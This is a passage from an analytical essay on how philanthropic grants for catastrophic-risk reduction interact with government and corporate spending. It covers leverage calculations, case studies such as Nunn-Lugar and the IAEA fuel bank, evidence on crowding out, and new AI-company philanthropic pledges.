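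A package can also pass the test while some of its parts fail. In one of Shulman and Thornley's examples, safer laboratory research would halve the chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and the monitoring network would halve the chance that the outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. Whichever measure the government adopts first cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the other then cuts it by only 0.25.

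The case is weaker for smaller countries. A country with a fifth of America's population that valued each life at a fifth as much would gain only about $26 billion from the same cut in risk. It would have no reason to pay for such a package alone, but it might join a coalition to share the cost.

Shulman and Thornley attribute the underspending to free riding and politicians' weak incentives. They suggest that people willing to make sacrifices for others should use their time and money to put these risks on the political agenda. Foundations can do this, within US tax law's limits on lobbying.

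### Calculating a grant's leverage

A donor can estimate her effect on a government decision by multiplying three things:

change in the chance of the decision × money moved × (value of the new use − value of the old use)

A $1 million grant to a group that wants the government to start a $300 million programme of AI testing might raise the chance of the programme from 10% to 12%. The grant would then move $6 million on average, a leverage of 6. If the government starts the programme, the group may be tempted to claim a leverage of 300.

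The last term depends on where the money comes from. In the earlier example, $1 million of government spending reduced the chance of catastrophe by 8 in a million, or 8 units, and the donor could achieve 10 units by spending her $1 million directly. If the $300 million would otherwise have had no effect on catastrophes, her advocacy grant is worth 6 × 8, or 48 units. If the legislature takes the money from vaccine research worth 7 units per $1 million, the grant is worth only 6 × (8 − 7), or 6 units, and she would have done better to spend the money directly. If the vaccine research was worth 9 units per $1 million, her successful campaign has increased the risk.

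The money's old use may also have had benefits unrelated to catastrophes, such as better roads or lower taxes. A donor who cares about people's lives in general should subtract these too.

Many grants only speed up a government decision. If the government would have started the same programme two years later anyway, the donor gets credit only for those two years of testing. They could still be very valuable if the danger is greatest at the beginning.

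### When several donors claim the same result

The government might start the $300 million programme only if one foundation pays $1 million for research and another pays $1 million to brief legislators. Each foundation could then truthfully say that its $1 million produced $300 million of spending, and together they would claim $600 million. If either grant alone would have been enough, removing just one would have changed nothing, so their claims would total zero.

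Double counting can lead to bad grants as well as exaggerated reports. If the programme is worth only as much as $1.5 million of direct philanthropic work, each foundation might compare the full $1.5 million with its own $1 million and decide to give. Together they would then spend $2 million on something worth $1.5 million.

Foundations that plan together can avoid this by comparing their combined cost with the combined result. To report their separate achievements afterwards, they can split the result into shares that add up to the total, such as half each. But a donor who arrives after the others have spent their money should compare only her own gift with the difference it makes, since her decision can't change what they spent.

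### Research before the Nunn-Lugar programme

The research that preceded the Nunn-Lugar programme could be an example of very high leverage. In 1983 the foundation Carnegie Corporation of New York began a grant programme on avoiding nuclear war. In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million over five years. By November 1991 researchers at Harvard had produced *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a report on how control of Soviet nuclear weapons could collapse along with the Soviet state. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) wrote that this report, which it had helped fund, led to the Nunn-Lugar Act.

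In *Nunn-Lugar Report*, Soskis (2013) compared such claims with the recollections of people involved. In the autumn of 1991 Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed using defence money to help the Soviet Union secure its weapons and to provide humanitarian aid. They had little support from the White House and withdrew the plan in mid-November.

Six days later, on 19 November, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar together with the report's main author, Ashton Carter. Carter briefed them, then stayed to draft a bill with their staff. Two days later he briefed 16 senators. The Senate passed the measure by 86 to 8 before the end of the month, and President Bush signed it on 12 December. It authorised $500 million according to several of Soskis's sources, but $400 million for fiscal 1992 according to the US Department of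 Defense. By December 2009, according to Lugar, the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles.

The failed plan is an unusually good comparison, because Congress changed its mind within weeks. But Carter's briefing was one of several new influences. Nunn had gained a Republican partner, and the senators now presented the money as an investment in American security instead of foreign aid. Four Soviet visitors had also come to Washington to ask for help. An American arms control expert later said none of it would have happened without Russian involvement.

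The evidence that Soskis collected doesn't support the claim that the Nunn-Lugar idea came from the report. Thomas Blanton, who was compiling a documentary history of the programme, told Carnegie Corporation of New York that it did, but Nunn had worried about Soviet weapons since at least August, and his staff and Lugar's were already working on a similar scheme when they met Carter. Soskis thought that a similar bill might have passed without the report, but almost certainly not as fast. The speed may have mattered a lot, since the Soviet Union ceased to exist two weeks after Bush signed the bill.

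Nobody has worked out the leverage, because Soskis couldn't establish how much the foundations spent or whether the universities would have paid for the research anyway. If the foundations spent $20 million and raised the chance of quick action by 25 percentage points, they moved an expected $100 million of the $400 million, a leverage of 5. If they got full credit for the $400 million, the leverage would be 20. At least three foundations, including the W. Alton Jones Foundation, supported the wider research, so they would have to share the credit in either case.

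The money's previous use strengthens the case for the foundations. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, which is critical of the programme, says that Congress transferred the $400 million from the Defense Department's operations and maintenance accounts, which pay for things like fuel, training and repairs. Leaving the money there would probably have done far less to secure Soviet warheads.

The case is still a poor guide to what the next policy grant will achieve, because foundations have little reason to document failed reports as thoroughly as one that helped change several senators' votes. A donor estimating the average leverage of policy research has to include the cost of the failures.

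### The $50 million fuel bank offer

Nunn's Nuclear Threat Initiative later tried a more direct way of moving government money. In September 2006 it offered the International Atomic Energy Agency $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the fuel for ordinary nuclear reactors. Plants that enrich uranium for fuel can also make material for bombs. Nunn argued that the reserve would remove a pretext for countries to build their own enrichment plants, according to BuzzFeed News' *The World's First Uranium Bank Is Getting Ready For Withdrawals*.

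The offer had two conditions. The agency had to receive another $100 million, or uranium of the same value, and it had to take the steps needed to approve the reserve. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI/IAEA Fuel Bank Hits $100 Million Milestone* lists what governments promised:

| Government | Promised |
|---|---|
| United States | $50 million |
| European Union | $32 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million |
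| Kuwait | $10 million |
| Norway | $5 million |
| Total | $107 million |

Governments promised the bank about $107 million on top of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's $50 million, so the apparent leverage was 107/50, or about 2.1. The offer seems to have had a real effect, because governments made their promises after it and stopped just above the amount it required. But several of them already wanted to discourage new enrichment plants and might have found another way to guarantee fuel supplies. If there was an even chance that governments would have paid for something equivalent anyway, the expected leverage was about 1.1.

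A conditional offer is less risky for a donor than ordinary advocacy, because she keeps the money if governments don't respond. Buffett still had to keep his $50 million available for years. Governments met the financial condition in 2009, and the agency's board approved the reserve in December 2010, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IAEA Board Agrees to Create International Nuclear Fuel Bank*.

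The fuel bank is also a clear case of double counting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative described the governments' money as matching its pledge, while the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Applauds EU Contribution to IAEA Fuel Bank* (2008) described the pledge as matching the governments' money. Both descriptions were right. Just before Kuwait joined, the other governments had promised $97 million, so Kuwait's $10 million released Buffett's $50 million, and Kuwait could have claimed a leverage of 5. By the same reasoning, Norway could have claimed none, because the other governments' promises came to $102 million without Norway's.

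None of these ratios measures how much the bank reduced risk. The bank reduces the risk of nuclear war only if it persuades some country not to enrich uranium. Such a decision is hard to observe, because a government that decides against an enrichment plant may never announce that it considered one. The bank could also succeed without selling any fuel, since it exists to reassure countries that they can buy fuel in an emergency.

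### An asteroid telescope that donors couldn't afford

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA relied mostly on ground-based telescopes and expected to miss the deadline. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a Californian nonprofit led by the former astronaut Ed Lu, announced that it would take on the search itself by raising about $450 million from donors to build a space telescope called Sentinel. NASA agreed to provide communications and data analysis worth roughly $30 million, according to Scientific American's *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt*.

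B612 needed $30–40 million a year to keep its telescope on schedule. SpaceNews reported from its tax filings that it took in about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013, most of which went on running costs. B612 missed its milestones, and NASA ended the agreement in August 2015.

NASA had spent only about $200,000 and 500 hours of staff time on the agreement, but Sentinel may also have delayed a public telescope. Mark Sykes, who worked on a proposed NASA telescope called NEOCam, told Scientific American that "the promise of something for free" was impeding NASA's investment in its own telescope. If he was right, B612's leverage was negative, because its promise held back public money without producing a telescope.

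Sykes had an obvious stake in the question, and later events only weakly support his explanation. NEOCam became NEO Surveyor, and NASA didn't formally commit to building it until late 2022, seven years after dropping Sentinel. Something other than B612 must have held NASA back for most of that time.

NASA put the telescope's development cost at $1.2 billion and promised to have it ready for launch by June 2028. It has since bought a launch for about $100 million, scheduled for no earlier than September 2027. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reported that the project was ahead of schedule and that planetary defence had strong support from both parties in Congress.

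Since NASA had a legal duty to find these asteroids, it would probably have built a space telescope eventually, whatever donors did. Advocates may have brought it forward. Dreier (2022), in *NEO Surveyor is confirmed*, called the telescope a top priority of recent advocacy by The Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration. This doesn't show how much the advocacy achieved, but advocacy was probably a better use of small donations than Sentinel. B612's revenue over two years, about $2.8 million, was 0.6% of what Sentinel would have cost. If spending the same $2.8 million on advocacy had raised the chance that NASA would build its $1.2 billion telescope by one percentage point, it would have moved $12 million on average, about four times as much.

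### A government that drew in companies and philanthropists

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a government-led fund for alignment research, attracted private money rather than the reverse. The institute launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 the total had grown to more than £27 million, with OpenAI's £5.6 million making up nearly half of the increase. The fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and supported 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

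If the 60 projects used the full £27 million, each received £450,000 on average. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects and OpenAI's contribution for about 12 more. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also described its grant as increasing the number of already-vetted projects the fund could support. This is good evidence that the fund grew, but total spending on AI safety may have grown by less.

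Some backers would probably have spent their contributions on AI safety anyway. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for technical safety research before it joined. OpenAI does its own alignment research, and outsiders can't tell whether its £5.6 million contribution reduced its spending on that research. The contributions from UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency weren't private money attracted by the government, because both are British public bodies. Public bodies in Canada and Australia also took part.

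The UK AI Security Institute names its backers but doesn't say how much each one gave, so the leverage can't be calculated. For example, if all of OpenAI's £5.6 million was new money for AI safety, but half of the other £6.4 million would have gone to the field anyway, the expansion added £8.8 million instead of £12 million.

Money that was only redirected could still have become more useful. A foundation with no alignment specialists can rely on the institute's expert reviewers. OpenAI can fund independent researchers without choosing them, which makes their independence more credible. OpenAI said it valued the institute's existing selection process and pool of reviewed proposals, both of which government money had helped create. In this case, public spending made private money more useful, so the two were complements.

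One successful round doesn't show that a government can draw in £12 million every year. In February the UK government said a second round would open in the summer, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* told researchers to expect applications to reopen then. But by August the institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

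### Whether donors should steer public money

The more leverage a donor has, the more her choices replace those of voters. The political theorist Rob Reich makes the general case against this in *Just Giving* (2018). He argues that large foundations turn private wealth into public influence, but the people who run them don't have to win elections or keep customers. The foundations also benefit from tax breaks, so other taxpayers help pay for their choices.

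Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological weapons, raised a similar concern in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2019. She worried that large philanthropic grants for work on the most extreme biological risks could lead her field to neglect more likely ones. A donor can influence public priorities in this way without lobbying anyone, because governments often get advice from experts the donor funds.

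Reich thinks democracies should keep foundations because they can fund experiments. Companies usually need a profit fairly soon, and politicians want results before the next election, but a foundation can support an uncertain idea for decades. If the idea works, an elected government can decide whether to adopt it for everyone, so voters keep control of the larger budget.

The operation at Vinca fits this defence well, because governments later ran similar operations with their own money. The research before Nunn-Lugar mostly fits too, because senators were free to ignore Carter's report and 86 of them voted for the bill. But few citizens could have arranged a private meeting with two senators, as Hamburg did. The fuel bank fits less well, because a donor designed the project and set the price before any government had agreed to it, although each government was free to refuse.

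Reich's defence of philanthropy as experimentation doesn't cover a campaign for a particular bill. Supporters of such a campaign need a different argument, such as that companies will lobby anyway. If philanthropists stayed silent about AI rules, legislators would hear mainly from firms with money at stake.

Shulman and Thornley think people who care about the distant future should press governments to fund only what passes a cost-benefit test based on citizens' own willingness to pay, including what they would pay for moral reasons. For example, if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to help humanity recover from a disaster, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges for survivors. On this view, donors could try to persuade people to pay more, but they shouldn't urge governments to spend more than people want.

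This would protect voters from the most extreme demands, but the result of the test still depends on who estimates the risks. People who want more spending have produced many of the estimates, and the working paper by Shulman and Thornley lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Governments could reduce the problem by commissioning their own estimates from people who don't depend on those donors.

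## Whether one funder's money displaces another's: the evidence

Each of the four views depends partly on a guess about how one funder reacts when another spends more. Economists have measured such reactions for decades, but mostly for ordinary charities, university research and health aid, and mostly by studying how donors respond to governments. A donor needs to know how governments and companies will respond to her, but there is much less evidence about that.

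### Donors in the laboratory and outside it

Experiments can show whether people treat other people's money as a replacement for their own. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes an early one, in which students could share money with a stranger. Some donors started with $18 and their partners with $2. Others started with $15 and their partners with $5, as if a government had taxed the donor $3 and given it to the partner. A donor who cares only about how much each person ends up with, and who would have given at least $3 in the first case, should give $3 less in the second. Donors did give less in the second case, but by less than $3.

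*Government support and charitable donations* (de Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the results of many earlier studies. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced private giving by 64 cents on average. *Crowding-out or crowding-in* (de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking) gives a 95% confidence interval of 58 to 70 cents for this average. But in data from outside the laboratory, an extra dollar of government support was associated with 6 cents more in donations. About two-thirds of all the estimates showed private giving falling as government support rose, and the rest showed it rising.

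Donors' knowledge of government funding probably explains part of this difference. People in an experiment see the tax, and only a few others are contributing. De Wit and colleagues note that donors outside the laboratory know very little about how much government money charities receive. Someone who doesn't know that her local food bank has won a grant can't cut her donation in response.

Data from real charities can also hide displacement. After a hurricane, both the government and private donors give more to charities that house people, so grants and donations rise together even if each grant discourages some donors. A popular charity may attract both kinds of money because its donors also elect the officials who fund it.

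One British study looked at 5,000 charities that applied for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005, and compared how the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants changed. The grants weren't random, but winning one was unrelated to how a charity's income had been changing beforehand. According to IZA World of Labor, winning a grant didn't reduce a charity's other income, and medium-sized charities attracted slightly more.

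A study of US state lotteries between 1989 and 2009 found that lottery money for education reduced private donations to education by 8%. Some states had advertised what their lotteries paid for, which explained part of the fall. This fits the idea that donors respond mainly to funding they have heard about.

In experiments, people cut their own gifts by about two-thirds of a dollar for each dollar they know others contribute, even when the experimenter tells them everything. This gives the pooled view some support, but neutrality would require them to cut their gifts by the full dollar. Ordinary donors, who know much less, seem to cut theirs very little.

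### Charities that stop asking

A grant can reduce donations even if no donor hears about it, because the charity may put less effort into raising money. Andreoni and Payne (2011) tested this in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, using tax returns from 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002. Most provided social services, housing or food. The average charity received about $905,000 a year in government grants and $787,000 in donations, and spent $91,000 on fundraising.

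A simple comparison of grants and donations showed no crowding out, but an event such as a hurricane can raise both at once and hide the effect. Andreoni and Payne therefore looked for changes in grants unrelated to a charity's popularity. They used the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which can affect how much government money reaches local charities but probably doesn't affect how generous residents feel. They estimated the effect of fundraising using changes in charities' debts and building costs, which managers notice but donors mostly don't.

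With these methods, a $1,000 grant reduced donations by $757. The charity spent $141 less on fundraising, and each fundraising dollar would have brought in about $5.64:

donations lost through less fundraising ≈ $141 × 5.64 ≈ $796

Reduced fundraising therefore explained slightly more than the whole fall in donations, and donors themselves reacted by giving about $40 more. The charity also saved $141, so it had $384 more for its services ($1,000 − $757 + $141).

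The estimated fall in donations is very uncertain, with a standard error that implies a range from about $180 to $1,340. When Andreoni and Payne left out charities concerned with crime and the law, the estimate shrank to $548, and when they added environmental charities, it grew to $1,262. Congressional seniority also predicted grants only weakly, and in an unexpected direction, since charities in states with more senior Democrats received less. The role of fundraising is more convincing, because it explained at least 72% of the fall in every version they tried.

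Donations that one charity loses may go to another. If a food bank doesn't call a donor this year, she may give to a shelter that does. Andreoni and Payne knew of no estimate of how often this happens. An AI safety group that stops approaching donors after winning a large grant may likewise leave more money for similar groups, in which case the field loses nothing.

These findings complicate the pooled view. A grant can raise a charity's total funding by much less than the amount of the grant, roughly as Warr's theorem predicts, even if no donor tracks the total. But a funder can prevent this kind of displacement by requiring the charity to keep fundraising. Andreoni and Payne suggested making charities match part of each government grant with new donations. Groups that refuse to take more than half their income from one foundation already have a similar reason to keep fundraising.

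### Research funding tends to attract more

Universities show a different pattern. In *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016) examined whether a science field's funding from other sources rose or fell when its federal funding changed. They studied 3,460 fields at 266 American institutions from 2010 to 2014, counting chemistry at one university, for example, as one field. They adjusted for fixed differences between fields and used earlier funding levels to reduce the bias that arises because good departments attract money from all sources.

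They found that a 1% rise in federal funding went with a 0.411% rise in funding from nonprofits, which include foundations. That sounds like a large response, but the federal government paid for 63% of academic research in these years, while nonprofits, companies, and state and local governments each paid for only 5–6%. Assuming 5.5% for each gives a rough dollar value:

| Other funder | Rise when federal funding rises by 1% | Extra money per federal dollar |
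|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 0.411% | 3.6 cents |
| Companies | 0.468% | 4.1 cents |
| State and local governments | 0.217% | 1.9 cents |

Together, these funders added about 10 cents for each federal dollar in the same year. A field that gets more money from a funder one year tends to get more from it the next, so the model implies about 18 cents per federal dollar if the federal increase lasts.

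Lanahan and colleagues didn't claim to have shown that federal money caused the increases. Their results failed a standard statistical test of the method, although they argued that this test is unreliable for models like theirs. A few first grants could also have a large influence on the result, because nonprofits gave nothing in 30% of the observations and the model treats a change from nothing to a small grant as an enormous percentage increase.

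The response also varied widely between subjects. In mathematics and computer science as a whole, the study found that federal funding had no reliable effect on funding from any other source. But among the departments with the largest research budgets in those subjects, a 1% rise in federal funding was associated with a 1.06% rise in nonprofit funding and a 1.21% rise in company funding. Federal funding may therefore attract other funders to an established AI laboratory at a leading university but not to a new group elsewhere.

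Other estimates are mostly somewhat higher. ITIF (2020), from a think tank that favours more public spending on research, put the usual effect at 10 to 30 cents of extra private research spending per government dollar, and at 32 cents for medical research funded by the National Institutes of Health. ITIF (2013) summarised a World Bank review of nearly 40 papers, which found that government funding increases companies' research spending. All these figures are far below the £2 of private investment that the UK government expects from each public pound.

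Defence research provides a better test of cause and effect, because military budgets often change for reasons unrelated to an industry's commercial prospects. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used such changes to study industries in rich countries and individual French firms. When government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by 5–6%. If companies in an industry spend twice as much on research as the government does, each additional public dollar leads to at least one additional company dollar. One possible reason is that a government contract pays for laboratories and skills that the firm can also use for its own projects.

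The research studies support the distinct-roles view, because public money seems to make private research more worthwhile instead of replacing it. They give less support to the leverage view, which is about private money changing public spending.

They also cast doubt on any general rule that outside funding leads companies to spend less, but they don't test the replacement view directly. A defence contract pays a company to do research that it might otherwise find too expensive, whereas a donor who publishes a free method for monitoring AI agents gives companies something they might otherwise have had to pay for. Companies could easily spend more in response to the contract and less in response to the free method.

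### Health aid and governments' own budgets

Studies of foreign aid are the closest large body of evidence on how governments respond to outside money. *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) compared health aid with governments' own health spending from 1995 to 2006. For each dollar of health aid a government received, it spent at least 43 cents less of its own money on health. In *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013), some of the same researchers gave the figure as 46 cents, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 67 cents.

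By contrast, when aid went to organisations outside government, governments spent more of their own money on health. This matters for philanthropists, who usually fund nonprofits and universities. A nonprofit's clinic may create demand for public nurses and medicines, whereas money paid to the finance ministry can replace money the ministry had planned to spend.

Governments can have good reasons for moving the money. A country that receives $10 million for clinics may now need schools more than another $10 million of clinics. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, thought it more surprising that so much aid stays in the health sector. They noted that American states and cities had displaced 10 to 75 cents of each dollar received from a higher level of government, whatever the money was for. But nobody knows how much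 good the displaced health money did, because Lu and colleagues couldn't trace where it went.

In May 2012, Batniji and Bendavid published one of the best-known criticisms of the 43-cent estimate, an essay arguing that a few unusual data points had produced the result. Within weeks, they discovered that they had reported the wrong statistical model. The correct one gave an effect similar in size to the original estimate, so they withdrew the essay, as they explained in *Retraction* (2012).

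The later objections are harder to dismiss. Batniji and Bendavid looked at individual countries and found that, as aid rose, some governments cut their health spending, some didn't change it and others raised it. Farag and colleagues found that low-income countries cut their spending by only 14 cents per dollar of aid. Research in Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand suggested that governments spent more of their own money on HIV when donors spent more. Aid that extends a programme may displace less than aid that pays for something the government already funds.

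The data are also poor in a way that could exaggerate displacement. Researchers estimate a government's own health spending by subtracting the aid it received from its total health spending. If they overestimate the aid by $1 million, they also underestimate the government's own spending by $1 million, so aid appears to have replaced government spending. Such errors probably don't explain the whole result. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (2026) again found that aid paid through governments' budgets displaced their own health spending.

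Philanthropic gifts can also displace government funding in rich countries. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies of American higher education in which governments reduced subsidies when private donations rose. One suggested that private gifts let politicians move tax money to causes that win more votes.

A supporter of the leverage view should therefore be wary of paying for a government's routine work. If a donor gave a public AI testing institute $1 million and the treasury cut its own funding at the rate governments did when they received health aid, the institute's budget would rise by only about $540,000. Funding an outside group that shows what the institute is missing may be much less likely to displace government money.

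### The American cuts of 2025

Murray and colleagues pointed out that if a government cuts its health budget when aid arrives, it may not restore the budget when the aid stops. Foundations may also respond differently to gains and losses in other funding. The US government's cuts to foreign aid and science funding in 2025 tested this on a very large scale.

In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83% of the programmes at its aid agency, USAID, or about 5,200 contracts. USAID had managed more than $40 billion in fiscal 2023. In July, Congress took back about $8 billion it had already approved for foreign aid.

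The Associated Press reported that autumn that emergency funds for the cancelled programmes had raised more than $125 million from private donors in about eight months. This was 1.6% of the $8 billion. The $125 million leaves out some of what foundations gave directly to organisations they already supported, so the total private response was larger.

Most of the emergency money went through Project Resource Optimization, which USAID staff set up as the agency was closing. They looked for cancelled programmes that saved or improved lives at low cost and recommended 80 of them to donors. By September all 80 had funding, totalling more than $110 million, an average of about $1.4 million per programme.

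Foundations couldn't have replaced USAID. The largest, the Gates Foundation, had a budget of $8.74 billion for 2025, so it could have covered only about a fifth of USAID's $40 billion in spending even if it had dropped everything else. All American foundations together gave roughly $110 billion in 2024, and replacing USAID's spending would have taken more than a third of that.

The $8 billion that was cut was only about 7% of what foundations gave in a year, so its size doesn't explain why they replaced so little of it. They had promised much of their money to other causes, and some may have worried that filling the gap would make the cuts easier to defend. They may also have preferred their existing grants to most of what USAID had funded.

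The 80 rescued programmes suggest that a shortage of people to check programmes also limited how much donors gave. Donors funded everything on the list, so they might have paid for more if someone had checked more programmes in time. The staff who knew USAID's work best were losing their jobs while they wrote the list. With a larger team of grantmakers, donors could have given more than they seemed willing to.

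In science, too, replacement funding fell short of the losses. In June 2025, staff at the National Institutes of Health wrote in an open letter that the agency had terminated 2,100 research grants worth around $9.5 billion, although courts later ordered it to restore some of them. After the National Science Foundation ended many education research grants, a group of foundations led by the Spencer Foundation offered early-career researchers up to $25,000 each. That might let a researcher finish analysing her data, but it wouldn't replace a laboratory's multi-year budget.

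The cuts also affected pandemic preparedness. In May the US health department cancelled an award of about $590 million to the vaccine company Moderna for work on flu vaccines, including one against bird flu. In December CEPI, an international vaccine coalition funded by governments and foundations, promised up to $54.3 million for a late-stage trial of the bird flu vaccine. This saved an important part of the programme but replaced at most about 9% of the cancelled award, which also covered other vaccines.

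Members of the public also respond to funding cuts when they know about them. *Can Charitable Donations Compensate for a Reduction in Government Funding?* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2020) reports an experiment in which 2,458 people decided whether to give to a large Dutch charity. Telling them about actual cuts to its government funding increased the number who gave, but small donations from a few more people can't replace a ministry's grant.

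These responses support the distinct-roles view for large programmes, because no foundation took over USAID's job of delivering aid across whole countries. They support the pooled view for the most cost-effective projects, which philanthropists were willing to fund once the government stopped. The important number in the nuclear dispute was the share of official money spent on work a foundation would otherwise want to fund. For USAID, the 80 programmes were under 2% of the cancelled contracts, but this is a minimum because donors never got a longer list.

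### Funders who know one another

Displacement could be worse among funders of work on catastrophic risk than among average charitable donors. The few large foundations in AI safety talk to each other and often support the same groups. De Wit and colleagues say that having few other donors and clear information about what they give are among the conditions that strengthen crowding out in experiments. Two foundations considering the same grant may therefore behave more like participants in those experiments than like ordinary donors.

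However, a student who gives less keeps the difference, while a foundation has to give it to someone. If a donor pays for a $1 million evaluation that Coefficient Giving was about to fund, she displaces its whole grant to that project. If Coefficient Giving then moves the $1 million to its next-best AI safety proposal, total funding for AI safety still rises by $1 million, and she has in effect paid for that proposal. If it moves the money to farm animal welfare, total funding for AI safety doesn't change. She can't learn from the experiments which of these to expect.

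Co-funding also allows crowding in, where one funder's grant attracts money from others. A small foundation without AI specialists may follow a larger one that it trusts, just as other funders of university research may follow federal grants. The first $200,000 for a new biosecurity group could then bring in much more than $200,000. But following a leading foundation can also magnify its mistakes, because other funders may take its rejection of a group as proof that the group is weak.

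An AI evaluator that accepts money from a developer could lose some donations as well as credibility. De Wit and colleagues cite an experiment in which business funding reduced individual donations, perhaps because people suspected that the company was influencing the charity.

Results from health aid are hardest to apply to small gifts. Aid can be a large part of a poor country's health budget, so the finance ministry has strong reason to take it into account. The British treasury is unlikely to notice a $300,000 grant to a university group that studies AI control, but it would notice a $10 million gift to the government's AI Security Institute. An American official would almost certainly notice a $5 million gift to CAISI, whose yearly budget is about $10 million.

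None of these studies measured how much an AI company cuts its safety budget when a donor funds similar work. The replacement view therefore depends mainly on the argument about where a profit-seeking company stops spending. Evidence from other fields suggests that full displacement is generally unlikely, but doesn't rule it out for a commercially useful safety tool that a company was already planning to build.

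### Measuring it for AI safety and biosecurity

No published study appears to have measured displacement directly for AI safety or biosecurity grants. De Wit and colleagues wrote that research on how foundations, businesses and households affect one another's funding is rare, even for ordinary charities.

The UK's Alignment Project could supply the data for a first study, since it did not fund 41 of its 101 shortlisted proposals. Two years later, researchers could ask all 101 teams how much they had raised from other funders for the same work.

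Suppose the funded teams had received an average of £450,000 from the project and £50,000 from elsewhere, while the rejected teams had raised an average of £200,000 from elsewhere. Each grant would then have displaced about £150,000 of other funding on average, a third of its value. If teams' income from elsewhere typically varied by £300,000 around the average, the margin of error would be about 26 percentage points either way. That would be precise enough to distinguish the laboratory figure of 64% from zero, but not a figure of 20%.

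The funded proposals were presumably better on average, so they might have raised more than the rejected ones if they had been turned down too, in which case the comparison would understate displacement. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing only proposals that scored just above and just below the cut-off, although they would need to combine several funding rounds to have enough of them. They would also have to ask other funders how they used any money saved, since a grant can displace money from one project without displacing it from the field.

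The collapse of FTX in 2022 offers another way to test whether funders replace money that others withdraw. Its Future Fund had promised money to many AI safety and biosecurity projects, which then lost it for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Coefficient Giving invited affected grantees to apply to it instead. A researcher could follow every project on the Future Fund's list and record how many found new money within a year, how much and from whom. The result would probably understate how willing funders normally are to step in, because many projects needed help at once.

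Measuring companies' reactions would take more cooperation. A foundation could choose 20 safety topics it intended to fund and pick 10 at random to fund first. If companies then assigned fewer researchers to those 10 than to the others, the difference would be a direct estimate of displacement. Published papers would give only a rough count of who works on what, so the companies would have to share staffing and computing figures by topic. They could also record each safety project they cancelled because someone outside the company had already done the work.

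## Whether money is still scarce after the new AI fortunes

Even if no company or government reacts to a donor's gift, other philanthropists can change what it achieves. As they fund the best projects, the value of the next philanthropic dollar, R_p, usually falls. If philanthropic funding for AI safety doubled from $600 million a year, the middle of the 2024 estimate, to $1.2 billion, the next dollar would achieve half as much, assuming logarithmic returns.

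A rise of that size became plausible in 2026, because shares in Anthropic and OpenAI made their owners far richer and many of them had promised to give much of the money away. Coefficient Giving claimed in 2025 that outside donors could do 2 to 5 times as well as its main funder, so that figure doesn't reflect this new money.

### What the new donors have promised

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes reported what the company, its employees and its founders had promised to give. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, already held about 26% of that company. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the value of the foundation's holdings, as given in its latest tax filing.

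| Promise or holding | Value | Basis | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | 846.8 million shares at $87.64, the closing price on 23 November | No timetable for spending |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares | $23 billion | TechCrunch's estimate, at about $95 a share | Many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53 billion | TechCrunch's estimate, at about $95 a share | Depends on the employees' pledges |
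| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | Listing price of $83 a share | Revocable, and the founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | End of 2025 | Mostly OpenAI shares |

These add up to about $430 billion, although the rows use different prices and dates. That is more than 500 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024, but it is wealth that the donors would spend over many years.

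The value could also change quickly. Anthropic's share price moved by more than $30 in its first three days of trading, and a $10 fall reduces the value of the Public Benefit Fund alone by about $8.5 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion in total since 2014, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The fund can also grow, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to it each time the company's value rises by 50% from a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, so the first increase would come at about $124.50 a share.

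About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation-matching programme. The company adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges. Many of these shares may go into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity until the donor chooses who receives it. US law sets no deadline for paying the money out, so a gift to such a fund in 2027 might not reach a working charity for years.

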